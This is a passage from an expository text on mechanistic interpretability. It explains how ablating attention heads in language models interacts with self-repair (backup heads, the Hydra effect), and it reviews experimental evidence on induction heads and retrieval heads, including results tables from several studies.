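In this case only inserting the average removes the signal. The swap reverses it, and inserting zero reverses it and doubles its size. If the model is reading the false statement instead, inserting zero gives a dose of +2, which doubles the original signal. So two experimenters who both report that they "removed" a component may have made very different changes, even ones of opposite sign. With real components the average seldom falls exactly at the midpoint, so mean ablation does not always give a dose of zero.

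### Backup heads and the "Hydra effect"

Rushing and Nanda cite an early pruning study by Michel and colleagues, from 2019, as showing that removing individual heads need not significantly reduce performance. Voita and colleagues put a similar result in the title of their pruning study from the same year: specialised heads "do the heavy lifting, the rest can be pruned".

Removing some heads does little harm because the task doesn't use them. Other heads matter, but self-repair hides part of the effect of removing them. Wang and colleagues noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, while tracing how the model predicts "Mary" in the sentence about the store. They identified 26 heads that are mainly responsible for this prediction. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use that information to direct attention away from "John". Three *name mover* heads then attend to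 the remaining name and raise its score.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all three name movers with averages, the gap between the scores of the two names shrank by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads were now writing the correct name, and the team called the eight strongest *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the other four did various things, such as attending equally to both names.

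Gong and colleagues later measured how much backup heads can hide. In their tests, removing the three name movers reduced the gap between the names from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Testing heads separately could not have revealed this, because removing a completely dormant backup from the intact model changes nothing, just as removing a useless head does.

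Their method therefore tests every head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranks the heads by how much their importance grows. It identified the known backups much more reliably than methods that used only the intact model, scoring 0.94 against 0.67 for the best of them. When the team removed the name movers but kept the outputs of the heads it had identified fixed at their original values, performance fell sharply, so those heads had been compensating for the removal.

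Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from *dropout*, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues showed that this can't be the general explanation, because they found the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers by swapping in outputs from other prompts, and tested the model on 1,209 prompts about facts. In one example, removing the attention in layer 18 increased the contribution from layer 20. They named this self-repair the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

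Late feed-forward blocks contributed too. They normally lower the score of the model's leading answer, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that raised that score was removed. In the middle layers, where the repair was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

### How complete the repair is

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributed 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 after its removal, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They removed each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of text and found that later components often made up for part of the loss, but seldom all of it. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after the removal.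 Across several models, normalisation alone could make up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat this figure as rough.

Another part came from what they call *anti-erasure*. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron, responding to that head, subtracts 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

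Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair generally works this way. They propose that the components that seem to compensate are counterweights, which already opposed the signal before ablation and stop opposing it once it is removed. They tested this by varying how much of the signal they removed. A backup that switches on should do little until the signal is weak enough, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the amount removed. In four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 components responded reliably, and their responses were close to linear. Lines fitted at three removal levels predicted the response at two others with a typical error of 9% of its range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the team could test also fitted a line, and all seven were counterweights.

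This is good evidence against a simple switch, at least for the components tested, but weaker evidence for a general theory. The team chose the 81 components because they wrote words related to truth and falsity. The team also claims a straight-line response only for doses between −1 and +1, and zero ablation can be equivalent to a dose well outside that range.

Layers also counteract one another in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and that the strength of the reversal depends on the strength of the previous layer's output. Weakening one layer would then also weaken the next layer's reversal of it. The paper did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so the pattern cannot explain the original backup heads.

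### What self-repair does to a dissociation

Whichever account is right, a small drop after an ablation does not show that a head was unimportant. The three name movers are the main heads that write the answer in the intact model, yet an experimenter who measured only the score after removing them might have judged them unimportant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. A head's direct contribution in the intact model is therefore worth measuring alongside the damage from its removal, since a large contribution with little damage is a sign of repair.

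A surviving ability can also mislead, because the removed heads may normally contribute to it. The forum post *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning* tested Llama-3-8B on pairs of numbers such as (28, 59) and (13, 29), in which the second number is twice the first plus three. Removing all 64 heads in layers 10 and 11 did not significantly change the answer. To find out where the model worked out the rule, the author copied the residual stream from a run with examples into a run without them. In the intact model, layer 12 was the earliest layer at which copying transferred the task. After the removal, the earliest was layer 14, and heads in layer 13 had become very active. Removing the heads in layer 13 moved the earliest layer to 16, and the model still answered correctly after the author ablated layer 15. The correct answers therefore do not show that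 the heads in layers 10 and 11 had nothing to do with the task. But this was a single task in one model, and strong activity alone does not prove that the later heads had taken over.

In a dissociation, removing a set of heads impairs ability A but spares ability B. B may never have used those heads, or it may have used them but had better backups than A did. Removing more heads in steps can help to separate these explanations, because an ability that relies on backups should eventually fail when the backups are removed too. For example, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a backup response in Pythia-410M that grows as retrieval heads are removed one by one.

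Some kinds of head may also receive more repair than others. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that induction heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair, while name movers clearly do. If so, removing ten induction heads may do more visible damage than removing ten heads of another kind that matter just as much to the intact model.

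## Induction heads and copying from the prompt

Researchers understand induction heads better than most other kinds of attention head. Elhage and colleagues traced the mechanism through the weights of small models without feed-forward blocks. Olsson and colleagues then proposed that the same mechanism might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. Removal experiments support part of that proposal. Models depend heavily on induction heads when they have to take an arbitrary label from the examples in the prompt, and much less when the task makes sense without the examples.

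### How two heads copy a sequence

If each word is one token, a model needs two heads in different layers to continue the prompt "red fox met red" with "fox".

The earlier one is a *previous-token head*. At every position it attends to the position just before and writes what it reads there into the residual stream. The vector at "fox" then contains the information that "red" came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, computes a query from the second "red". This query matches the key of any token that has "red" before it:

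| Position | Token | Preceding token, written by the earlier head | Does it match the query from the second "red"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | no |
| 2 | fox | red | yes |
| 3 | met | fox | no |
| 4 | red | met | no |

The induction head therefore attends mainly to "fox", and its value and output matrices raise the score of "fox" as the next token.

The match depends almost entirely on what came before "fox", so the circuit can copy any sequence, including random tokens that never occurred together in training. It can also lead the model to a wrong prediction. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that their models became worse at predicting "Potter" there when induction heads formed during training.

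This circuit needs at least two layers. A head scores a pair of positions using only the vectors at those two positions, and in the first layer the vector at "fox" contains nothing about "red", so an earlier head has to add that information. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head attends from the second "red" to the first and copies its position, and the induction head then shifts that position forward by one.

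Real induction heads do more than follow this simple rule. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported that his group had replaced heads' attention weights with idealised patterns in two-layer models without feed-forward blocks, then measured how much of each head's contribution survived. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token preserved 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token of the text preserved about 65%. Allowing for matches on two tokens in a row added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's contribution to come from something else.

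### Scoring heads on random tokens

The repeated random sequence that Aoyama and Wilcox used is also the usual test for induction heads in larger models. Suppose that the prompt contains two copies of a sequence of T tokens. If a(i, j) is the attention weight that a head gives to position j when it is at position i, the head's *prefix-matching score* is

score = (1/T) Σ a(T + t, t + 1), summed over t from 1 to T

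Position T + t holds the second copy of token t, and position t + 1 holds the token that followed it the first time. A head that always attended only to position t + 1 would score 1. In ordinary text, a head might attend to the right word simply because it is a plausible continuation, so the test uses random tokens.

Crosbie and Shutova scored each head on sequences of 50 random tokens repeated four times, excluding the most and least common tokens, and averaged the scores over five sequences. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. The scores form a continuum, so the experimenter has to choose the cut-off between induction heads and other heads.

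The prefix-matching score also covers only half of the definition. Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to raise the model's score for the token it attends to, which they measure separately. Crosbie and Shutova use the prefix-matching score alone because, they argue, many less relevant heads also copy, and they acknowledge that it is a proxy. Their selection probably includes a few heads that don't meet the full definition, since Olsson and colleagues found a small number of heads in models with more than 16 layers that match prefixes well but *lower* the score of the token they attend to.

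Some heads that pass both tests also respond to looser matches. Olsson and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, one induction head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct category. Another attended to the matching word in a different language, though later work distinguishes copying meanings from copying tokens. If a head that copies random tokens can also find an earlier example of the same type, it could help with few-shot tasks in which nothing repeats exactly.

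### Evidence from training and from small models

Olsson and colleagues built their case in 2022 from 34 models, with snapshots of each saved during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, typically after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window the token-loss difference, their measure of in-context learning, rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. (A nat is a unit of prediction error. A loss 0.4 nats lower means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability.)

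The timing could be a coincidence of a particular kind. Perhaps this is the stage at which models first learn to use one layer's output in another, and induction heads are only one of several mechanisms that then become possible. To test the connection, the team changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of two. Each head's key at position j became a mixture of the keys at j and at the position before:

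new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

where training sets s somewhere between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models showed the abrupt improvement, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and two-layer models showed it earlier. So the ability to match on the preceding token is enough to produce the jump. The result says less about large models, which have room for other mechanisms as well.

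The team removed one head at a time from models with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer, keeping all attention weights frozen. In the models without feed-forward blocks, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In the models with feed-forward blocks, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but the team called the evidence that these heads supply most of it only suggestive, because the neurons respond nonlinearly. In one six-layer model, removing a particular induction head increased in-context learning. The team did not ablate the largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence for them was mainly correlational.

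Freezing the attention weights also hid most of what previous-token heads contribute, so these experiments tested the second step of the circuit much better than the first.

The measure also does not distinguish small models from large ones. After the jump, the token-loss difference was about 0.4 nats in every model, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted text better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measure starts. The measure therefore cannot capture what makes large models better at few-shot tasks. Researchers still dispute whether induction heads drive few-shot accuracy.

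### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova tested few-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1% or 3%, about 10 or 31 heads in Llama and 23 or 69 in InternLM. They used mean ablation, with averages from 500 samples of ordinary English. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, using three random draws.

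In the "repetition" task, the model labels four letters "Foo" if they alternate, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random, as in Z E W F. Because the letters change from one example to the next, the model can't solve the task by copying a string of letters, although it could copy the label of a similar example. "Recursion" uses strings such as V D D D, and "centre-embedding" uses strings such as X B V B X. The word tasks use pairs such as "grape shark", and no example in the prompt has both the same pair of categories and the same words as the question.

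The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The two-way tasks have 10 examples in the prompt and a chance level of 50%, and the four-way task has 20 examples and a chance level of 25%.

| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
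| Llama-3-8B, recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two-way | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four-way | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, recursion | 88.5 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 85.1 |
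| InternLM2-20B, centre-embedding | 75.3 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 70.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two-way | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four-way | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

In Llama, removing ten induction heads eliminated most of the benefit of the examples on the letter tasks, and removing 31 left the model close to guessing. InternLM lost less. Tripling the number of removed heads made little further difference to its accuracy on the letter tasks, which stayed well above chance. Something other than the top-ranked heads must have supported that performance.

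Removing heads sometimes reduced accuracy less when the prompt contained more examples. With five examples of the two-way word task, removing 1% of the heads lowered Llama's accuracy from 83.1% to 72.1%. With ten examples, accuracy fell by only about three percentage points. Perhaps the weaker heads that remained could perform the task when the prompt contained more matches. However, a moderate loss of ability can also go undetected when accuracy is near 100%.

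The choice of ablation method made little difference to the letter tasks. When Crosbie and Shutova replaced the outputs with zeros, removing 1% of Llama's heads left its score on the repetition task at 59.5%, almost the same as when they used averages. The results for the random controls differed more. Removing 3% of heads at random lowered Llama's score on that task by only 0.1 points with zeros, against 11.6 points with averages. But the random heads came from any layer except the last in the zero version, and from the same layers as the induction heads in the averages version. Because both the replacement method and the choice of layers changed, the cause of the gap is unclear, but it fits the earlier warning that unmatched controls make a chosen set look more special than it is.

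### Blocking the attention pattern

A head with a high prefix-matching score may also do other things, and removing the head stops all of them. Crosbie and Shutova therefore kept the heads and used attention knockout to block only the links that an induction head should use. In the word tasks, they prevented each token from attending to tokens that had directly followed an earlier token of its own category. For instance, a word for a fruit could no longer attend to the animals that had followed earlier fruits. In the letter tasks, they blocked this pattern only for labels, colons and line breaks.

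They chose these links after looking at where Llama's highest-scoring heads attended. At the final colon, one head in layer 15 attended mainly to labels, especially "Foo", the right answer. At "ape", the second token of "grape", it attended to tokens that had followed other fruits. Other heads did not always behave this way.

In Llama, blocking the links in the top 1% of heads reduced ten-example repetition accuracy to 65.3%, while removing those heads reduced it to 59.7%. So most of the damage on this task came from losing that pattern of attention. On the two-way word task with ten examples, accuracy was 82.2% after blocking the links in 3% of heads and 69.4% after removing the heads, so the heads probably contributed something beyond this pattern.

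In InternLM, blocking usually did more damage than removal. With 3% of heads affected, repetition accuracy fell to 61.2% after blocking and to 72.5% after removal. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that the heads depend on the blocked attention pattern to work properly. A simpler possible explanation is that a blocked head still writes a full-strength output based on the wrong tokens, whereas a head replaced by its average writes nothing misleading about the current prompt. It is unclear why this would affect InternLM more than Llama.

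### What the models could still do

The Foo and Bar tasks show that induction heads matter, but they cannot show whether removing the heads left any ability intact, because the intact models are near chance on these tasks without examples. Crosbie and Shutova also used ordinary classification tasks that a model can attempt without examples. The next table gives Llama's accuracy before and after they removed the top 1% of induction heads. For the last column, they replaced meaningful answers such as "Yes" and "No" with "Foo" and "Bar".

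| Task | No examples | Ten examples | Ten examples, Foo and Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 92.4 → 92.8 | 94.6 → 92.5 | 94.0 → 70.7 |
| Is a sentence subjective? (SUBJ) | 52.6 → 52.7 | 74.7 → 60.7 | 69.8 → 49.7 |
| Is a comment hate speech? (ETHOS) | 70.0 → 69.2 | 80.2 → 79.8 | 70.3 → 51.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 71.1 → 67.2 | 79.4 → 72.6 | intact model near chance |
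| Yes-or-no question about a passage (BoolQ) | 77.8 → 76.7 | 79.6 → 78.2 | intact model near chance |
| Same sense of a word in two sentences? (WIC) | 51.4 → 51.3 | 61.6 → 57.1 | intact model near chance |

The film reviews give the clearest result. When the answers were "Positive" and "Negative", removing the heads lowered the score by about two points. When they were "Foo" and "Bar", it lowered the score by 23, while removing random heads lowered it by one. Both versions require the same judgement of the reviews, so the model could evidently still tell a good review from a bad one but had trouble working out from the examples which label stood for which. This single dissociation within one task supports the view that the heads help the model learn arbitrary labels from the prompt.

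InternLM did not show this effect on the same task, where removing the heads lowered its accuracy with Foo and Bar only from 94.1% to 93.4%. It did show a similar effect when judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, removing the heads lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 83.6% with meaningful answers, and from 80.1% to 61.7% with arbitrary ones.

Crosbie and Shutova summarise the ordinary tasks by the share of the benefit of examples that an ablation removes, where the benefit is accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. This percentage can mislead when the benefit is small. Llama lost 113% of its benefit on film reviews, but that benefit was only 2.2 points. On the subjectivity task, where the intact model's benefit was 22.1 points, removing induction heads took away 63.8% of it and removing random heads took away 11.8%.

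Two of the small accuracy changes on prompts without examples are also uninformative, because Llama was already close to guessing on the subjectivity and word-sense tasks before any heads were removed. The film reviews and the questions about passages are better tests of what the ablation spared. The passage questions are especially useful because they are sensitive to damage, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 71.9% when a random 1% of heads was removed. Induction heads mattered less for this task than random heads from the same layers.

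Which removal hurt Llama more depended on the task. On the subjectivity task with ten examples, it did worse without the induction heads (60.7%) than without random heads (73.2%). On questions about passages, with no examples in the prompt, it did worse without random heads (71.9%) than without induction heads (76.7%). The second difference is weak evidence that the randomly chosen heads are specifically responsible for reading comprehension, because it is an average over only three draws on one test, and one unlucky draw could have produced much of it. A convincing double dissociation would need a specific second set of heads, chosen for a reason, whose removal had the same effect on several tests.

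The experiment does well on two of the five checks. The heads were selected using a test on random tokens, unrelated to the tasks, and the main results recur in both models and under both kinds of ablation. But all the spared tasks are choices between two answers, so we don't know whether the damaged models could still recall facts or predict ordinary text as well as before.

### Inputs with and without a pattern

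A model can score near 50% accuracy either by guessing at random or by giving the same answer every time. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) therefore rebuilt the letter and word tasks and measured the model's *recall* for each class, meaning the share of inputs in that class that it labelled correctly. They also changed the word tasks so that the "no pattern" class contained a mixture of unrelated pairs instead of a second consistent pattern.

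In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the head with the highest prefix-matching score made little difference. Removing three or more reduced recall on letter sequences with a pattern by 75.4% to 76.7%, and on word pairs with a pattern by 53.1% to 63.2%. Removing three heads raised recall on letter sequences without a pattern. This suggests that the damaged model shifted towards the "no pattern" label, so the fall in recall on examples with a pattern reflects both this shift and a loss of the ability to tell the classes apart.

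The improvement faded as Doan and colleagues removed more heads, up to ten, and the model began to produce broken output. A model that no longer answers in the right format will fail any test, so its low score may not show the loss of a specific ability. This problem is easier to see than in Crosbie and Shutova's earlier experiment because Doan and colleagues counted whatever token came next as the answer. Crosbie and Shutova compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model whose most likely next token was nonsense would still have received a score. Llama-2-13B behaved much like Llama-3.1-8B, but the results for Qwen2.5-7B changed more smoothly.

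Doan and colleagues also found a similar effect when they switched off *repetition neurons*, feed-forward neurons that become more active when a model starts to repeat itself. To identify them, the team collected 1,000 texts in which a model had fallen into a loop and compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the loop began with its activity over the 30 tokens after. Switching off up to 250 of these neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered recall on inputs with a pattern by as much as 60%. The team suggests that induction heads detect the pattern and later neurons act on it. If so, losing pattern recognition after heads are removed does not show that the ability resides in those heads, because damage further along the same path has a similar effect.

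Switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers, by contrast, reduced repetitive output while largely preserving performance on the few-shot tasks. Getting stuck in a loop and recognising patterns in examples therefore depend on partly different neurons, though induction heads may contribute to both.

### Copying uses more heads than the score identifies

The tasks above combine copying with classification. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured copying by itself, using a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The measure, called *induction gain*, is

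G = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block

The first block is unpredictable, and the second is easy for a model that can copy, so a large gain means successful copying.

Wang chose the heads to remove by studying the weights, without running the model on any task. If W is the matrix with which one component writes to the residual stream and R is the matrix with which a later component reads from it, their *coupling* is

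C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is high when the later component reads from the same directions that the earlier one writes to. In GPT-2 small, the strongest writer into the keys of all five known induction heads was a previous-token head in layer 4. This is the two-step circuit again, recovered from the weights alone.

An algorithm that groups strongly connected heads then divided most of the model's 144 heads into five communities. One community had 30 heads, including all five induction heads. Replacing the outputs of these 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of the induction gain. For five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, the median loss was 1.9%. Removing only the five induction heads reduced the gain by 60.8%.

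More than a third of the copying ability therefore survived the removal of every head that the usual behavioural test had identified. Wang found that removing any one of the other 25 heads in the community had little effect, but together they could sustain a good deal of copying. Some may act as backups, while others may be weak induction heads that contributed all along, which would not involve self-repair. Either way, an ability that survives the removal of the top-ranked induction heads might still depend on copying.

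The 30 heads are more than a fifth of the model's heads, and they are not devoted to copying, since they include two of the three name mover heads that supply "Mary" in the sentence about the store. Wang reports that the ablation also works in other models, up to Pythia-2.8B, but comparison with random heads is harder in larger models. A community there can contain over half the heads in a layer, so a random set with the same number of heads in that layer must include some of the community's own. Wang therefore added a second control of equal size, drawn only from heads outside the community.

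A related experiment shows how easily the loss of copying can be a symptom of wider damage. Wang used the couplings to find two directions in the residual stream that seemed important for induction, and deleted them at every layer. This affects every component that uses those directions, so it is a much broader intervention than removing heads. It removed between 82% and 96% of the induction gain in six models, but it also made them worse at ordinary text:

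| Model | Induction gain removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 |

A rise of 1.3 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about a quarter of its former probability. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of these models' vocabularies, produces a loss of only 10.8 nats. The three Pythia models had lost nearly all their ability to predict text, so their failure to copy is unsurprising. The damage to GPT-2 large was more selective but still considerable.

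Deleting two random directions had almost no effect on these six models. In a seventh, GPT-Neo-125M, random deletions removed 60% to 98% of the induction gain. Wang excluded it from the comparison because deleting a chosen pair of directions could not have had a clearly larger effect than deleting a random pair.

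## Retrieval heads and finding facts in long documents

Users of language models often need to find one fact in a long document. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, proposed that a few attention heads do most of this retrieval and named them *retrieval heads*. When they removed these heads, models could no longer find facts in long prompts but still answered exam questions from stored knowledge. Part of this contrast is well supported, but the rest is weaker than it looks because some of the scores that didn't drop were already too low to fall.

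### The needle-in-a-haystack test

Greg Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test in 2023. The experimenter hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. A typical needle is a recommendation that visitors to San Francisco eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

If a model could answer without the needle, the test would partly measure stored knowledge, so Wu and colleagues checked by hand that the models could not. Newer models may have seen the popular needles during training, so *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a random string of characters as the needle and asked the model for "the magic word".

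### The retrieval score

The retrieval score measures how often a head attends to exactly the token that the model is about to output. A head *copies* a needle token when the model outputs that token and the head's strongest attention falls on the same token inside the needle. The score for one test is

retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copies / all tokens in the needle

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", each word is one token, and the model outputs all ten tokens. Four invented heads would score as follows.

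| Head | Where its strongest attention falls | Tokens copied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On the word that the model outputs, except at "sunny" | 9 | 0.9 |
| B | On the word that the model outputs, but only at "Dolores" and "Park" | 2 | 0.2 |
| C | Always one word further along the needle | 0 | 0 |
| D | On the first token of the prompt, with 40% of its attention spread over the needle | 0 | 0 |

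Heads C and D score zero, even though they might carry useful information about the needle. Head A scores close to the maximum even if its output doesn't raise the probability of the words it attends to, because the score measures only the query-key half of the head.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, combining three needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten positions in each text. They averaged each head's score over these tests and counted it as a retrieval head if the average was above 0.1. A head that copies one token out of ten in every test has the same average, 0.1, as a head that copies the whole needle in a tenth of the tests. The team therefore also recorded how often each head copied at least one token. In a version of Llama-2-7B with extra training on long texts, 12 heads did so in every test.

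The models came from four families, and most had between 6 and 34 billion parameters. In all of them, 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half to three quarters scored zero. Wu, Wang and colleagues added in their 2025 revision, published under the same title, that fewer than 1% scored above 0.5. Retrieval heads existed before any training on long texts. A base model's head scores correlated at more than 0.8 with the scores of the same heads after chat training or training on longer texts.

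Which heads count as retrieval heads still depends on the measurement. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) used a simplified score with the same cut-off and counted between 81 and 95 retrieval heads in one OLMo model, depending on the lengths of the test texts. The simplified score correlated at only 0.54 with a stricter measure of copying, so the two measures would pick partly different heads.

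### How they differ from induction heads

Wu and colleagues based the idea of retrieval heads partly on induction heads, but in their view induction heads infer a rule from patterns in the prompt, while retrieval heads pass on whatever information the context requires. Most of their tests also contain no worked examples, so the model has no pattern of questions and answers to continue.

Induction heads and retrieval heads are harder to tell apart by what they do at a given token. Suppose the model has just output "Dolores". An induction head finds the earlier "Dolores" in the needle and attends to the token after it, "Park". If the model then outputs "Park", the induction head has copied a token from the needle, which counts as retrieval.

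A simple induction head could not copy the whole needle this way. It would have no earlier needle word to match at the start of the answer, when the model has to use the question to find the right sentence. It would also be unreliable after "in" or "on", which probably occur hundreds of times in a long haystack. A head that copies the needle reliably must match more than one preceding word, or use information about the question that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. But Scherlis's experiments showed that real induction heads also do more than match one word, so the difference between them and retrieval heads is one of degree.

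*HeadMem* (2026) compared each head's score on repeated random tokens with its score on a retrieval test and found a correlation across all heads that is very unlikely to be due to chance. This makes it likely that removing retrieval heads also removes some induction heads. It doesn't show how many of the *top* heads are the same, because a correlation across a thousand heads depends mostly on the many that score low on both tests. Wu and colleagues did not check whether their ablated models could still repeat random tokens, so their results cannot separate finding a fact from copying it.

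### Removing retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of removing heads on new needles, which they had not used to choose the heads. In the long-text version of Llama-2-7B, the needle score was 63.6 after they removed the top 20 retrieval heads and 94.7 after they removed 20 random heads. When they removed the top 50, about 5% of all heads in a model of this size, all the models tested scored below 50. Removing random heads had a much weaker effect.

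After the team removed the heads with scores above about 0.4, the models' answers began to leave out details of the needle. One model recommended going to Dolores Park on a sunny day but omitted the sandwich. As the team removed more heads, models increasingly invented answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. In those cases, the strongest retrieval heads attended mainly to the first tokens of the prompt, which many heads attend to when they find nothing relevant. In a third kind of error, models reported an irrelevant part of the haystack. This also occurred in intact models when retrieval heads attended to the wrong sentence.

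Wu and colleagues suggest that the answers were partial because each head holds a small piece of the needle. This fits their finding that some heads copied the whole sentence while others copied only phrases such as "in Dolores Park". The weaker heads may have contributed all along, or self-repair may have made them more active after the removal.

The random controls are less strict than the second of the five checks requires. Wu and colleagues describe them only as random heads that are not retrieval heads, so they may lie in different layers from the retrieval heads. *HeadMem* shows why a few random draws can mislead. Removing its retrieval heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score on one test from 82.5 to 54.4, but removing some random sets also lowered it greatly. In each of the five most harmful random sets, a single head caused much of the drop. When that head was kept and the rest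 of the set removed, the scores were 69.0 to 86.1. This supports the claim that retrieval heads matter specifically, but many random sets were needed to show this.

### What survived and what did not

Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on other tasks. In one, the model answered questions about recent news articles using the text provided. The others were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions with four options) and MuSiQue (questions that require combining several facts). For these three, the model either wrote out its reasoning first or gave only an answer. The news and MuSiQue scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, while the GSM8K and MMLU scores are percentages of correct answers.

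| Test | Intact | 50 retrieval heads removed | 100 retrieval heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 55.7 | 47.5 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| MuSiQue, with reasoning | 11.4 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 11.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
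| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| MuSiQue, answer only | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 12.5 |

The clearest evidence of harm comes from the news questions, where removing 100 retrieval heads left the score 23.1 points lower than removing 100 random heads did. Removing the random heads had almost no effect.

Removing retrieval heads also impaired written reasoning. In one example, the ablated model had to add up the cost of three pairs each of shorts, trousers and shoes. It used the wrong price for the trousers and left out the shoes. A model that reasons in steps has to keep referring to the question and to its own earlier steps, and Wu and colleagues argue that retrieval heads make this possible. But removing 100 random heads also more than halved the GSM8K score, to 21.3, so long chains of reasoning are probably fragile in general. Removing retrieval heads instead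 lowered the score to 2.0, and the large gap between these two scores is the specific contribution of retrieval heads.

The three answer-only tests are meant to show which abilities survive the ablation, but they are not equally informative. On GSM8K, the intact model got only 2.5% right without written reasoning, so its score could hardly fall. On MuSiQue, it started at 17.2 and dropped slightly, about as much as when random heads were removed. Only on MMLU could the score fall far, because the intact model was well above the 25% expected from guessing. It still scored 57.2 with 50 retrieval heads removed and 54.0 with 100 removed.

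The two MMLU rows are a good example of a single dissociation. With 50 heads removed, the model scored close to chance when it reasoned in writing, but did as well as before when it answered directly. The questions were the same, so the model still had the knowledge. This resembles Crosbie and Shutova's result with film reviews, where the ablated model could judge the reviews but had trouble using arbitrary labels.

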